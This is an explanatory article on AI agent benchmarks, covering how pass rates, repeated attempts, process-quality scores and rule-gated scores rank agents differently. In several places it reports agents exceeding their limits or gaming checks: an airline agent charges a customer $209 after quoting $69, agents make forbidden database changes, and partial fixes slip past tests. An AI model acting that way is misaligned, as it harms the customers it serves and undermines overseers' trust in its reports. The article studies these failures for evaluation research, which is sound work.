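# When Agent Benchmark Rankings Disagree with Finer-Grained Evaluation

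## How agent runs become a ranking

An AI agent is a language model that does a task in many steps by calling tools. It runs a command or queries a database, reads the result, and chooses the next action until it finishes or reaches a set limit. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for what counts as success, and publish the results as leaderboards. Most leaderboards rank agents by a single number, the share of tasks passed.

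That order sometimes changes when the same runs are examined more closely. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found that Mistral-Large-3 scored 0.68 and Kimi-K2-Thinking 0.61 on the retail half of a customer-service benchmark. When they stopped counting successes that broke the rules, Mistral-Large-3 scored 0.16 and Kimi-K2-Thinking 0.27. This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of the same agents when the measure changes. To judge whether the second order is better than the first, we need to know how the two measurements differ, starting with how a run becomes a row on a leaderboard.

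### From a task to a row

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code that let it act over many steps. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) places AI systems on a spectrum, where a system counts as more agentic if its environment is complex, it needs little supervision, and the model itself directs the flow of control.

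OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The task is based on a report that kernS, a function in the Python mathematics library sympy, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The agent receives the text of the report and a copy of the library from before the fix. In a typical run, the model searches the code for kernS, reproduces the crash, edits a file and outputs a message that the job is done. The full record of the run, including every action and every response from the environment, is called the trajectory.

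The grader then decides whether the run succeeded. Here it is a set of tests that the agent never sees. One test checks that kernS now returns the right expression for the input in the report. This test failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it. Other tests check that the rest of the library still works. The run scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks one old function scores the same as an empty patch. The leaderboard operator averages 500 of these scores and reports the result as a percentage. This is a coarse score, a single number per agent that leaves out the trajectories and everything else about the runs. A fine-grained evaluation is any second assessment of the same agents that uses more of each run than whether it passed.

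Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code (which includes tests), models and people. Code graders are fast and reproducible but can reject a valid solution that the task's author did not foresee. A language model used as a grader, or LLM judge, handles open-ended work better but needs calibration against human graders, who are slow and expensive.

A leaderboard row scores an agent configuration, meaning the model together with its scaffold, tools and budget, not the model alone. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) makes this the starting point for interpreting any ranking. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. Budget also matters. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues called a model up to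 five times, with a little more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. The accuracy of this simple strategy did not differ significantly from that of the best agent architecture they tested.

Comparing models fairly requires holding the rest of the configuration fixed. The SWE-bench site has a separate "Bash Only" view for this purpose, while its main leaderboard mixes many kinds of system. Even a fixed scaffold may suit some models better than others.

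### The benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from 2,294 issues in 12 Python projects, each paired with the human fix and its tests. OpenAI hired developers to screen the tasks and kept 500 that they judged fair. It stopped reporting scores on the subset in February 2026, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The benchmark remains useful for studying rankings because results for each task are public for 134 submissions. Some reported scores don't cover all 500 tasks; Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, uses 484.

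**tau-bench and tau2-bench.** *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline while a second language model plays the customer. The agent must follow a written policy. The grader compares the final database with the one correct end state and checks that the agent's messages contain any required facts. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but can do only one of these. The agent passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode.

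**Terminal-Bench** tests command-line work, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a sealed software environment, a test suite and a reference solution. The benchmark's developers supply Terminus-2, a deliberately minimal scaffold for comparing models on equal terms. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the benchmark are both in use.

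**The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL)** is a common system for running other people's benchmarks and recording what each run costs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used it for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, and had language models search many of the trajectories for shortcuts and dangerous actions. They found that Claude models did better with one web-browsing scaffold and OpenAI models with another, so the order of two models can depend on the software around them.

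### Pass rates, repeated attempts and agreement between rankings

The pass rate, or success rate, is the share of runs that the grader marks as successful. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that a baseline agent solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, a pass rate of 58.33%.

Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so researchers often run each task several times. Two statistics then become available. **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, Yao and colleagues estimate them as

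pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average over tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on three of four attempts. There are six ways to pick two attempts from the four, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. The plain pass rate is 0.75.

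These statistics can rank agents differently without any dispute about a single verdict. Imagine a steady agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, and an erratic one with a 55% chance on every task:

| Agent | Pass rate | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Erratic | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The erratic agent leads on the pass rate and trails badly on pass^2. Real agents fall between these two example agents. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass rate of about 61% on tau-bench's retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 0.61 to the eighth power, or about 2%. The model therefore solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, which the pass rate alone doesn't show.

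Researchers often compare whole rankings using **Kendall's tau**, which is the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (exactly opposite). If one measure ranks four agents W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them X, W, Y, Z, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Swapping Y and Z instead of W and X also gives 0.67. Two rankings can therefore have a fairly high tau and still disagree about which agent is best, so someone choosing one agent should also look at the top of the list.

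A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses it to compare LLM judges with human evaluators across tasks, and on one measure the values range from 0.32 to 0.55. Without ties, those values would mean that the judges and humans order about 66% to 78% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

### When the order flips

Let agent A lead agent B on pass rate, so that P_A is greater than P_B. Now suppose reviewers re-examine the passes and reject some of them, and let h be the share of an agent's passes that they reject. The strict rate, meaning surviving passes divided by all runs, is P(1 − h). This is a gated score: a success rate that counts a pass only if the run also meets further conditions. B overtakes A when

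P_A(1 − h_A) < P_B(1 − h_B)

or, after dividing both sides by P_A(1 − h_B),

(1 − h_A) / (1 − h_B) < P_B / P_A.

The left side measures how well A's passes hold up relative to B's. The right side measures how close B was to begin with.

Suppose A passes 60 of 100 tasks and B passes 55, and reviewers reject 15 of A's passes and 5 of B's. Then h_A is 15/60 = 0.25 and h_B is 5/55 ≈ 0.09. The left side is 0.75/0.91 ≈ 0.83 and the right side is 55/60 ≈ 0.92, so the order flips, with strict scores of 45 for A and 50 for B.

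If reviewers reject the same share of both agents' passes, the left side equals 1 and the order cannot flip, however large that share is. For example, rejecting half of each agent's passes changes scores of 60 and 55 to 30 and 27.5. Only a difference between the agents' rejection rates can flip the order, and near the top of a leaderboard a tiny difference is enough. Huang discusses two SWE-bench Verified submissions with pass rates of 0.792 and 0.788, or 396 and 394 tasks. Rejecting three of the leader's passes and none of the other's would reverse their order.

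Graders also fail good runs. Let m be the share of an agent's failures that reviewers find to be successes after all. The corrected rate becomes

P(1 − h) + (1 − P)m

and B overtakes A when this quantity is larger for B. In the example, A has 40 failures and B has 45. If reviewers accept 8 of A's failures and 2 of B's, the corrected scores are 45 + 8 = 53 for A and 50 + 2 = 52 for B, and A is back in front. An audit that examines only the passes can thus report a reversal that a full audit would cancel.

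The share h is the fraction of passed runs that truly failed, whereas the grader's false positive rate is the fraction of truly failed runs that it passes. Suppose a grader passes one failed run in ten and never rejects a good one. An agent that truly solves 80 of 100 tasks gets 82 passes, so h is about 2%. An agent that truly solves 20 gets 28 passes, so h is about 29%. The agents are still ranked correctly. Sampling luck aside, a grader that beats chance misorders agents only if its errors favor some of them over others. Errors that occur at the same rates for every agent narrow the gaps between scores but don't change the order.

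### Four sources of disagreement

The arithmetic is the same whatever makes the two measures differ, but the appropriate remedy is not.

**The benchmark and the finer-grained evaluation may measure different things.** Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids, and still pass tau-bench because the final database is correct. A reviewer who fails that run is applying a second standard, even though the database check was accurate. Statisticians call the quantity that a score is meant to estimate its estimand. For an agent leaderboard, the estimand includes the task mix, the grader and any rule about cost. Scores with different estimands can disagree and both be right. The remedy is to state the estimand and either publish both scores or openly make one a condition for counting the other.

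**The verdict may be wrong by the benchmark's own standard.** The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task import a function, get_annotation, that the task description never mentions. OpenAI found that many valid fixes fail because of that import. Nobody intended to measure whether agents can guess function names, so the remedy is to repair the tests and grade the runs again.

It can be hard to tell which of these two diagnoses applies. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 tau2-bench episodes and graded them with both the benchmark's own check and an LLM judge. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. Im concludes that the judge measures something different, since it reads the conversation and the benchmark checks the final state. This is partly right, but the judge also passed at least 10 of 11 episodes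 in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. Those verdicts are mistakes if the judge's job is to decide whether the agent handled the request correctly.

**The gap may be noise.** The worked example above has this problem. With 100 tasks each and pass rates of 60% and 55%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points if the two sets of results are independent, so A's original 5-point lead and B's strict 5-point lead are both weak evidence. Comparing the agents task by task on the same tasks can make the estimate more precise, but often not enough to separate them. Huang could not separate 39 of the 45 pairs among the top ten SWE-bench Verified submissions, using a 95% interval and a minimum gap of 2 points after giving each code repository equal weight. The remedy is to run more tasks or more attempts, or to report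 tiers, which are groups of agents that cannot be separated with the available data.

**Pass-or-fail scoring may discard how much of a task an agent completed.** Suppose one agent finishes five of ten long tasks and gets nowhere on the others, while a second finishes four and gets 80% of the way through the other six. The first leads 5 to 4 on passes, but the second leads 8.8 to 5 with partial credit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) awards partial credit on tasks that can take hundreds of steps. Failures also differ in severity. Kapoor and colleagues point out in their work on HAL that a web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details. A graded score can capture these differences, but someone has to decide what partial success is worth and how much worse one failure is than another.

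Most proposals to reform agent leaderboards start from one of these four diagnoses. Researchers who worry about rule-breaking want to score the process or count a success only if the agent followed the rules. Those who distrust the graders want to repair them, and those who see mainly noise want to declare ties. Others want partial credit, while defenders of the plain outcome score reply that finer measures introduce their own errors. They favor different remedies largely because they disagree about which problem contributes most to the disagreement between rankings.

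## Ranking agents by the quality of their process

Suppose two agents fix the same bug. The first reads a few files, finds the cause, makes a small edit and runs the tests. The second keeps trying similar edits until one works. SWE-bench Verified scores both runs as 1. Penalizing rule violations wouldn't separate them either, because neither agent broke a rule. Many researchers think the first run deserves a higher score, so they score the trajectory itself and rank agents by the quality of their process.

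### Why two passes may not be worth the same

Human developers have already fixed the bugs in SWE-bench, so a pass matters because it suggests that the agent will fix new bugs too. The best argument for ranking agents by their process is that an agent that found the cause of a bug seems more likely to do that than one that stumbled on a patch. Tests also check only part of what a good fix should do. An agent that understood the problem has probably handled the untested part as well, whereas one that works by trial and error tends to stop at the first version that seems to work.

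In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's process holds information that its result doesn't. Their agents wrote a test for a bug that was still present in the code. To count as good, the test had to pass once the real fix went in, pass again on a second run, and keep failing after an unrelated change. Only 16.6% of 1,255 runs met that standard. Yan and colleagues asked whether an LLM judge's score for the process helped predict which runs met it, when they already knew each run's cost and visible result (whether the test ran, and whether it failed on the buggy code).

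Adding the process score from a 32-billion-parameter judge raised the AUC, the chance that a good run gets a higher prediction than a bad one, by 0.050. Scores from four smaller judges added nothing distinguishable from zero. When the prediction also included eight simple counts, such as the number of files read and tests run, the large judge's score added 0.020. So the process holds a little extra information. The visible result here was a far weaker check than SWE-bench's hidden tests, though, and a stronger grader would probably leave less for the process to add.

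The stronger evidence comes from training. Developers often train smaller models on passing runs by larger ones, which treats every pass as an equally good lesson. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, scored 155,144 passing runs with seven measures that need only the event log. The measures include whether the agent narrows the set of files it touches, whether its next action matches its stated intention, and whether it changes approach after an error. Li and colleagues then trained the same model on 1,024 passing runs from the top of this ranking, from the bottom, or at random, and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified:

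| Training data | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Best-scoring passes | 27.6% |
| Random passes | 24.8% |
| No extra training | 24.4% |
| Worst-scoring passes | 21.8% |

Training on the lowest-scoring passing runs left the model weaker than no extra training. Short runs don't explain the result, since training on high-scoring runs matched in length to the random ones still gave 27.0%. But Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so the gap between best and random, 14 tasks out of 500, could be partly luck. The 29-task gap between best and worst is harder to attribute to luck. Software-engineering students also preferred the higher-scoring of two passing runs in 78.7% of the comparisons where they gave a consistent answer.

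*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern at three model sizes. A 30-billion-parameter model had an average task score of 0.479 after training on 5,000 randomly chosen passing runs, and 0.569 after training on 5,000 passing runs with high process scores. *SWE-Prime* (2026) reports that training on a selected tenth of the passing runs worked better than training on all of them. However, *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 16 ways of filtering runs and found that the number of runs mattered more than their quality.

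The training results are strong evidence that passing runs are not all alike. They don't show that a leaderboard should rank agents by process, because a run can be poor training data for another model and still produce a good repair.

### How AgentLens scores a run

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, made the most thorough attempt to rank models by the quality of their process. They collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all using the same open-source scaffold, OpenHands.

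AgentLens first labels every step as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing source files), verification (running tests or rereading an edited file) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). Fixed rules assign the labels, taking into account what happened earlier in the run. For example, opening a test file is exploration before any edit but can be verification afterwards. To check the rules, five engineers and two language models labeled 200 steps. Their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.933, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, and the rules matched their consensus 93.8% of the time.

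The next problem is telling useful work from waste. Earlier work had turned runs into graphs and measured the effort in them, but *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) concedes that such measures alone can't show whether the effort was useful. Sahoo and colleagues compare each run with other runs that passed the same task. They merge five passing runs into a reference graph. Runs that begin with equivalent steps share a trunk, and the graph branches where they diverge, so each path from start to finish is one solution that worked. Two steps count as equivalent if, for instance, they touch the same function or run similar search commands. They never score a run against a reference graph that includes it.

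Only 47 of the 60 tasks had enough passing runs for a reference. That left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

Sahoo and colleagues then combine several signals into two different scores. They use the first, f, to test whether the signals can tell passing runs from failing ones. The second, q, is the quality score that ranks the models. With every signal on a scale from 0 to 100, the weights are:

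| Signal | What it measures | Weight in f | Weight in q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | Whether the run takes the reference steps in roughly the same order | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Coverage | Share of reference steps that appear in the run | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Coherence | Forward progress through the phases, with few retries | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Temporal profile | Whether the mix of phases early, midway and late resembles the reference | 0.35 | – |
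| Stage completeness | Share of the reference's phases that the run matches | – | 0.18 |
| Workflow similarity | Longest sequence of phases in common with the reference | – | 0.12 |
| Outcome | 100 for a pass, 0 for a failure | – | 0.10 |

(For coverage, f uses the whole graph and q uses only the best-matching path.)

Coherence is the easiest signal to work through by hand. It equals

forward moves / (forward moves + backtracks) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions)

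where a forward move goes from exploration to implementation, say, and a backtrack goes the other way. One of the paper's examples has 6 forward moves, 2 backtracks, 4 transitions that stay in the same phase and 4 blind retries. Its coherence is 6/8 × (1 − 4/12) = 0.5. A run that explores, edits and verifies, with no backtracks or retries, gets 1.

Coherence and outcome are the only parts of q that don't depend on the reference. The other 65 points out of 100 measure how closely a run resembles other runs that passed. So q measures both quality and conventionality, and a run can have one without the other.

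### What counts as a Lucky Pass

Passing runs with a q of at least 70 are Ideal, those from 47 up to 70 are Solid, and those below 47 are Lucky. By this standard 229 passes (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky. A set of rules sorts the Lucky Passes into five kinds:

| Kind | Number | Mean steps | Description | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | 35.6 | Repeated attempts until one works | GPT-4.1 (18), GPT-5.2 Codex (12) |
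| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12.1 | A partial fix that the tests accept | GPT-5.2 Codex (14), GPT-5.3 Codex (12) |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | A quick edit with no check afterwards | Opus 4.6 (17) |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 15.5 | A sound solution unlike the reference | Opus 4.6 (5), GPT-5.2 Codex (4) |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | A very long, unfocused search | GPT-4.1 (5) |

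The differences between models are probably the study's most useful finding for developers. Opus 4.6 tends to find a fix and stop without testing it, while GPT-4.1 tends to continue after it has a working fix. On one Django task, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix, ran the test suite successfully at step 43, and then spent 57 more steps looking through the same directories. The run used 2.62 million tokens. These two problems need different remedies, but a pass rate doesn't show either one.

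The name "Lucky" fits some of these runs better than others. In a Sphinx task, GPT-5.2 Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it, confirmed the fix and ran a further check. It scored 37, well inside the Lucky tier, mainly because it covered only 11.3% of the reference steps. Lucky passes also don't generally contain more waste than Ideal ones. Regression loops, where an agent keeps returning to an earlier phase, appear in 47.6% of Ideal passes and only 18.0% of Lucky ones, since Ideal runs tend to be longer. The exception is blind retries, which are about as common in both tiers but waste 11.4 steps in Lucky runs, compared with 2.7 in Ideal ones.

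Sahoo and colleagues compare five passing runs on one task from the Python library requests. GPT-4o found the faulty call, fixed it, added a test and reviewed its changes, and scored 88. Opus 4.5 explored more than it needed to and scored 67. Opus 4.6 made an untested edit in four steps and scored 33. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 32 for writing a script that reproduces the bug, and GPT-4.1 scored 22 for 34 steps of searching. According to the paper, neither of these last two runs edited the source code, so they may not be real passes.

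An agent that doesn't change the source code can't have fixed the bug, so either the tests pass on the broken code or the record of the run is incomplete. If the tests are at fault, a process score is a roundabout way to find that out. Which explanation is right matters for the totals, because this one task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes.

### Two rankings of the same eight models

Sahoo and colleagues rank the models by the average q of their passing runs. The order bears almost no relation to the order by pass rate:

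| Model | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Pass rate | Mean quality of passes | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 4 | 7 | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 8 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 6 | 5 | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% |
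| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 4 | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3 | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% |

Eight models make 28 pairs. The two rankings put 15 pairs in the same order and 13 in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is (15 − 13)/28, or about 0.07. Twelve of the 13 reversals involve at least one of the three models with the lowest pass rates, which overtake models that solve far more tasks.

GPT-4o makes the largest move, from last to third. It passes only about a third of its runs, but the process in those runs tends to be tidy. This can happen because the ranking averages quality over passing runs only and ignores how many there are. An agent that solved one task in a hundred would finish first if its process on that task were good enough. A model could even rise in this ranking by failing more often. If GPT-4.1's 26 Lucky Passes had all failed, its pass rate would have fallen from 59.9% to 46.0%,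 but its average quality would have gone up. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, saying that GPT-4o's position is conditional on success and that the quality score should complement the pass rate, not replace it.

A fairer test of the "lucky" diagnosis is to stop counting Lucky Passes as successes and leave everything else alone. This is the gated score from the previous section, P(1 − h), with the Lucky share as h. Sahoo and colleagues don't report it, but multiplying the columns of their table gives:

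- Opus 4.5: 87.5%
- Sonnet 4.5: 85.9%
- Opus 4.6: 62.8%
- GPT-5.2 Codex: 52.1%
- GPT-4.1: 46.0%
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 39.6%
- GPT-5.3 Codex: 38.9%
- GPT-4o: 33.5%

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex change places, and they end up 0.7 points apart. With about 240 runs each, the standard error of that difference is more than 4 points if the runs are independent, so even this reversal is weak evidence. GPT-4o stays last, and would pass GPT-4.1 only if reviewers rejected at least 42% of GPT-4.1's successes, even if they rejected none of GPT-4o's.

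Four ways of combining the same runs show that most of the change in ranking comes from how the quality scores are averaged, and little of it from Lucky Passes. The last two are recalculations from the published figures, not results from the paper.

| Way of combining the runs | GPT-4o's rank | Pairs reversed against pass rate | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality of passing runs | 3 | 13 of 28 | 0.07 |
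| Mean quality of all runs | 4 | 8 of 28 | 0.43 |
| Mean quality with failures counted as 0 | 8 | 1 of 28 | 0.93 |
| Pass rate without Lucky Passes | 8 | 1 of 28 | 0.93 |

The Lucky shares still matter. Opus 4.6 loses more than 14 points when its Lucky Passes stop counting, and its lead over GPT-5.2 Codex shrinks from 12.7 points to 10.7. But the gaps between these models were mostly too wide for such losses to change the order.

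### What the checks settle and what they leave open

Sahoo and colleagues anticipated several objections, the first being that a weak model might pass only easy tasks, which are easier to do tidily. They repeated the quality ranking on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, and the order didn't change. Across all 47 tasks, a task's failure rate did not correlate with the average quality of its passes. This is good evidence against the objection, but it isn't complete, because GPT-4o may have passed a shared task once in five attempts and Sonnet 4.5 every time. The ranking may therefore still compare one model's best attempts with another's typical ones.

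Including the failed runs addresses that worry. GPT-4o drops to fourth, behind Opus 4.6, but only because q gives 10 points for passing. Without those points it is third again, since its failures score unusually well too (47.1 on average, against about 37 for the two Codex models). GPT-4o does seem to work in a more orderly way than most of the others, but it still fails about two runs in three, so orderly work does not ensure success.

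Another objection is that a model might benefit from having its own runs in the reference. Rebuilding the references without the scored model lowered seven of the eight scores by a few points at most. The resulting ranking matched the published one exactly and had a tau of 0.86 with the ranking from rebuilt references that allowed the model's own runs. Finally, reclassifying the 15 divergent but valid solutions cuts the Lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4% and doesn't change how the models rank by that share.

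The ranking is fairly stable under these checks, but a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights in f by searching for the combination that best separated passes from failures in 278 pilot runs. That is an odd target for a method meant to measure what a pass/fail result misses. It favors whatever passing runs have in common, and a score that separated passes from failures perfectly would add nothing to what pass rates already show about the order of the models. In practice, f gives a random pass a higher score than a random failure 76.6% of the time.

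The ranking uses q, however, and the paper doesn't explain where the weights in q come from. The Lucky cutoff of 47 has no special meaning on q either. In the pilot runs, 46.4 was the best dividing line between passes and failures on f. Sahoo and colleagues rounded it up to 47 and applied it to q, a different score that automatically gives every pass 10 points. The Lucky share also depends on which passing runs go into the references. It was 10.7% with the original set and 8.3% with a rebuilt one.

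Nobody has shown that AgentLens's Lucky Passes are worse in ways a user would notice. The human annotators checked the labels on individual steps, not whether Lucky runs produced poorer patches. Missing verification is the most plausible reason to expect poorer results, and the paper lists it as a fault in 94.3% of Lucky Passes. But 65 of the 122 Lucky Passes contain at least one verification step, so the fault often means less checking than in the reference rather than no checking at all.

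It is also unclear how much an agent's own testing is worth. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models handled long chains of coding requests, and 8.6% of their submissions failed hidden tests. The failure rate was 8.3% among submissions that followed a successful local test run, which suggests that passing local tests is weak evidence of a good patch. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, so we can't infer much about agents that skip testing.

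The released AgentLens data could help answer part of the question. It has almost five runs per model per task, so one could check whether a model with a pass labeled Lucky fails that task more often on its other attempts. If so, the label helps predict failures that a single pass can't; otherwise, it describes a style of working.

### TRACE and research agents

Process matters in a different way for deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write an answer with sources. A correct answer may rest on a source that doesn't support it, and a reader who wants to check the work needs the sources to be right. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a score for such agents. It is 0 when the final answer is wrong. Otherwise it is

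utility = √(efficiency × cognitive quality)

so one bad component can't hide behind a good one. An agent with 0.9 for efficiency and 0.1 for cognitive quality gets 0.3, where a plain average would give 0.5.

**Efficiency** falls as the total cost of the agent's actions rises, with an extra penalty for consecutive steps that find nothing new. A step finds something new if it returns text closer in meaning to the correct answer than anything the agent has already seen.

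**Cognitive quality** is the average of two parts. *Evidence grounding* uses a language model to estimate how likely the cited evidence is to support each claim in the answer, and a single unsupported claim can bring the score close to zero. *Robustness* measures how quickly the agent recovers from planted misinformation. It equals exp(−0.1 × D), where D is the average number of steps before the agent finds something useful again, so an average delay of five steps gives about 0.61.

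Chen and colleagues also measure how much of a reference solution an agent needs as a hint before it succeeds 90% of the time. Without hints, AgentFounder and DeepSeek-V3.1 each solved 4% of 50 very hard tasks, but AgentFounder needed 22% of the solution to reach the 90% rate and DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 35%. This is a sensible way to compare agents on tasks that almost all of them fail.

On the main set of 500 tasks, the rankings by pass rate and by utility order 7 of the 36 pairs of agents differently, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.61. The last column is the product of pass rate and utility, for a reason explained below, and is also a recalculation. Ranks are in parentheses.

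| Agent | Pass rate | Utility | Pass rate × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% (1) | 0.85 (2) | 0.665 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4% (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.664 (2) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% (3) | 0.65 (7) | 0.428 (6) |
| WebSailor-V2 | 62.5% (4) | 0.78 (4) | 0.488 (3) |
| AgentFounder | 60.1% (5) | 0.81 (3) | 0.487 (4) |
| ReSum-GRPO | 58.8% (6) | 0.75 (5) | 0.441 (5) |
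| GLM-4.5 | 55.2% (7) | 0.62 (8) | 0.342 (8) |
| WebSailor (first version) | 54.1% (8) | 0.68 (6) | 0.368 (7) |
| ReAct baseline | 48.3% (9) | 0.59 (9) | 0.285 (9) |

DeepSeek-V3.1 falls from third to seventh, mostly because it has the lowest efficiency of the nine agents (0.68). AgentFounder rises from fifth to third, and the top two swap places.

Wrong answers should count as 0, yet Gemini's average utility of 0.88 is higher than its pass rate of 75.4%, so its correct answers would have to average about 1.17. Most likely, Chen and colleagues averaged over correct answers only, the same choice that lifted GPT-4o in AgentLens. If so, multiplying each average by the pass rate counts the wrong answers as 0. The reversals then drop from seven to four, tau rises to 0.78, and the top two narrowly return to their original order. DeepSeek-V3.1 still falls to sixth because the score includes efficiency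 as well as accuracy, at the equal weights that Chen and colleagues chose.

This result may not hold elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also tested six of the agents on two public benchmarks, BrowseComp and GAIA, where DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked last on both pass rate and utility. The robustness score also needs more support. In one comparison on tasks full of misinformation, an agent with a robustness of 0.81 lost slightly more accuracy (21.2 points) than an agent with a robustness of 0.65 (20.7 points).

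Other studies find varying agreement between process and outcomes. *MiroEval* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between process and outcome scores for deep research agents. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark unrelated to the other work of that name, reports correlations of only 0.40 to 0.69 between formal checks and five LLM-judge scores across 15 systems.

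ClawTrack is the most useful comparison, because Wu and colleagues averaged both process and outcome scores over every attempt, successful or not. An LLM judge rated each step of 20 models' runs on 229 everyday and professional tasks. A count from their results shows that the process and outcome rankings disagree on 19 of 190 pairs of models, for a Kendall's tau of about 0.8. The two scores agree much less on individual runs, where the correlation between process quality and success is 0.47. Averaging over hundreds of runs removes most of that disagreement, so a process score can add information about a particular run and still barely change the ranking of models.

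## Refusing credit for successes that break the rules

A process score deducts points for clumsy work. For worse faults, some researchers would be stricter and count a run as a failure if the agent broke a policy, invented a fact or misinformed the user, however good the final state was.

In one airline run from tau-bench, a customer asked Mistral-Large-3 to upgrade a ticket from basic economy to economy. The agent quoted a price difference of $69 without looking up the fare, and the customer agreed to pay that from a gift card. The agent then took $209 from the card without asking again. The final booking matched the benchmark's expected result, so the run passed. Cao and colleagues call this a corrupt success, meaning a correct final state reached by violating the procedure.

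Averaging several quality scores would let the agent offset the overcharge with good marks for speed and politeness, but a company that deployed it would still have to deal with an angry customer and a refund. This is a reason to use a gate instead, where one serious violation cancels the agent's success regardless of its other scores.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao and colleagues built such a gate and named the method Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on tau-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task and GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then acted as the judge. It received the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript, and gave a yes or no on each of six conditions:

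| Condition | A run meets it if |
|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The policy allowed everything the agent did |
| Policy faithfulness | Everything the agent said about the policy was true |
| Execution consistency | The agent's account of its actions matches the actions it took |
| Data faithfulness | The prices, dates and other details it gave match what its tools returned |
| Intent adherence | The agent respected the customer's stated wishes |
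| Question fulfillment | The agent answered every direct question or explained why it didn't |

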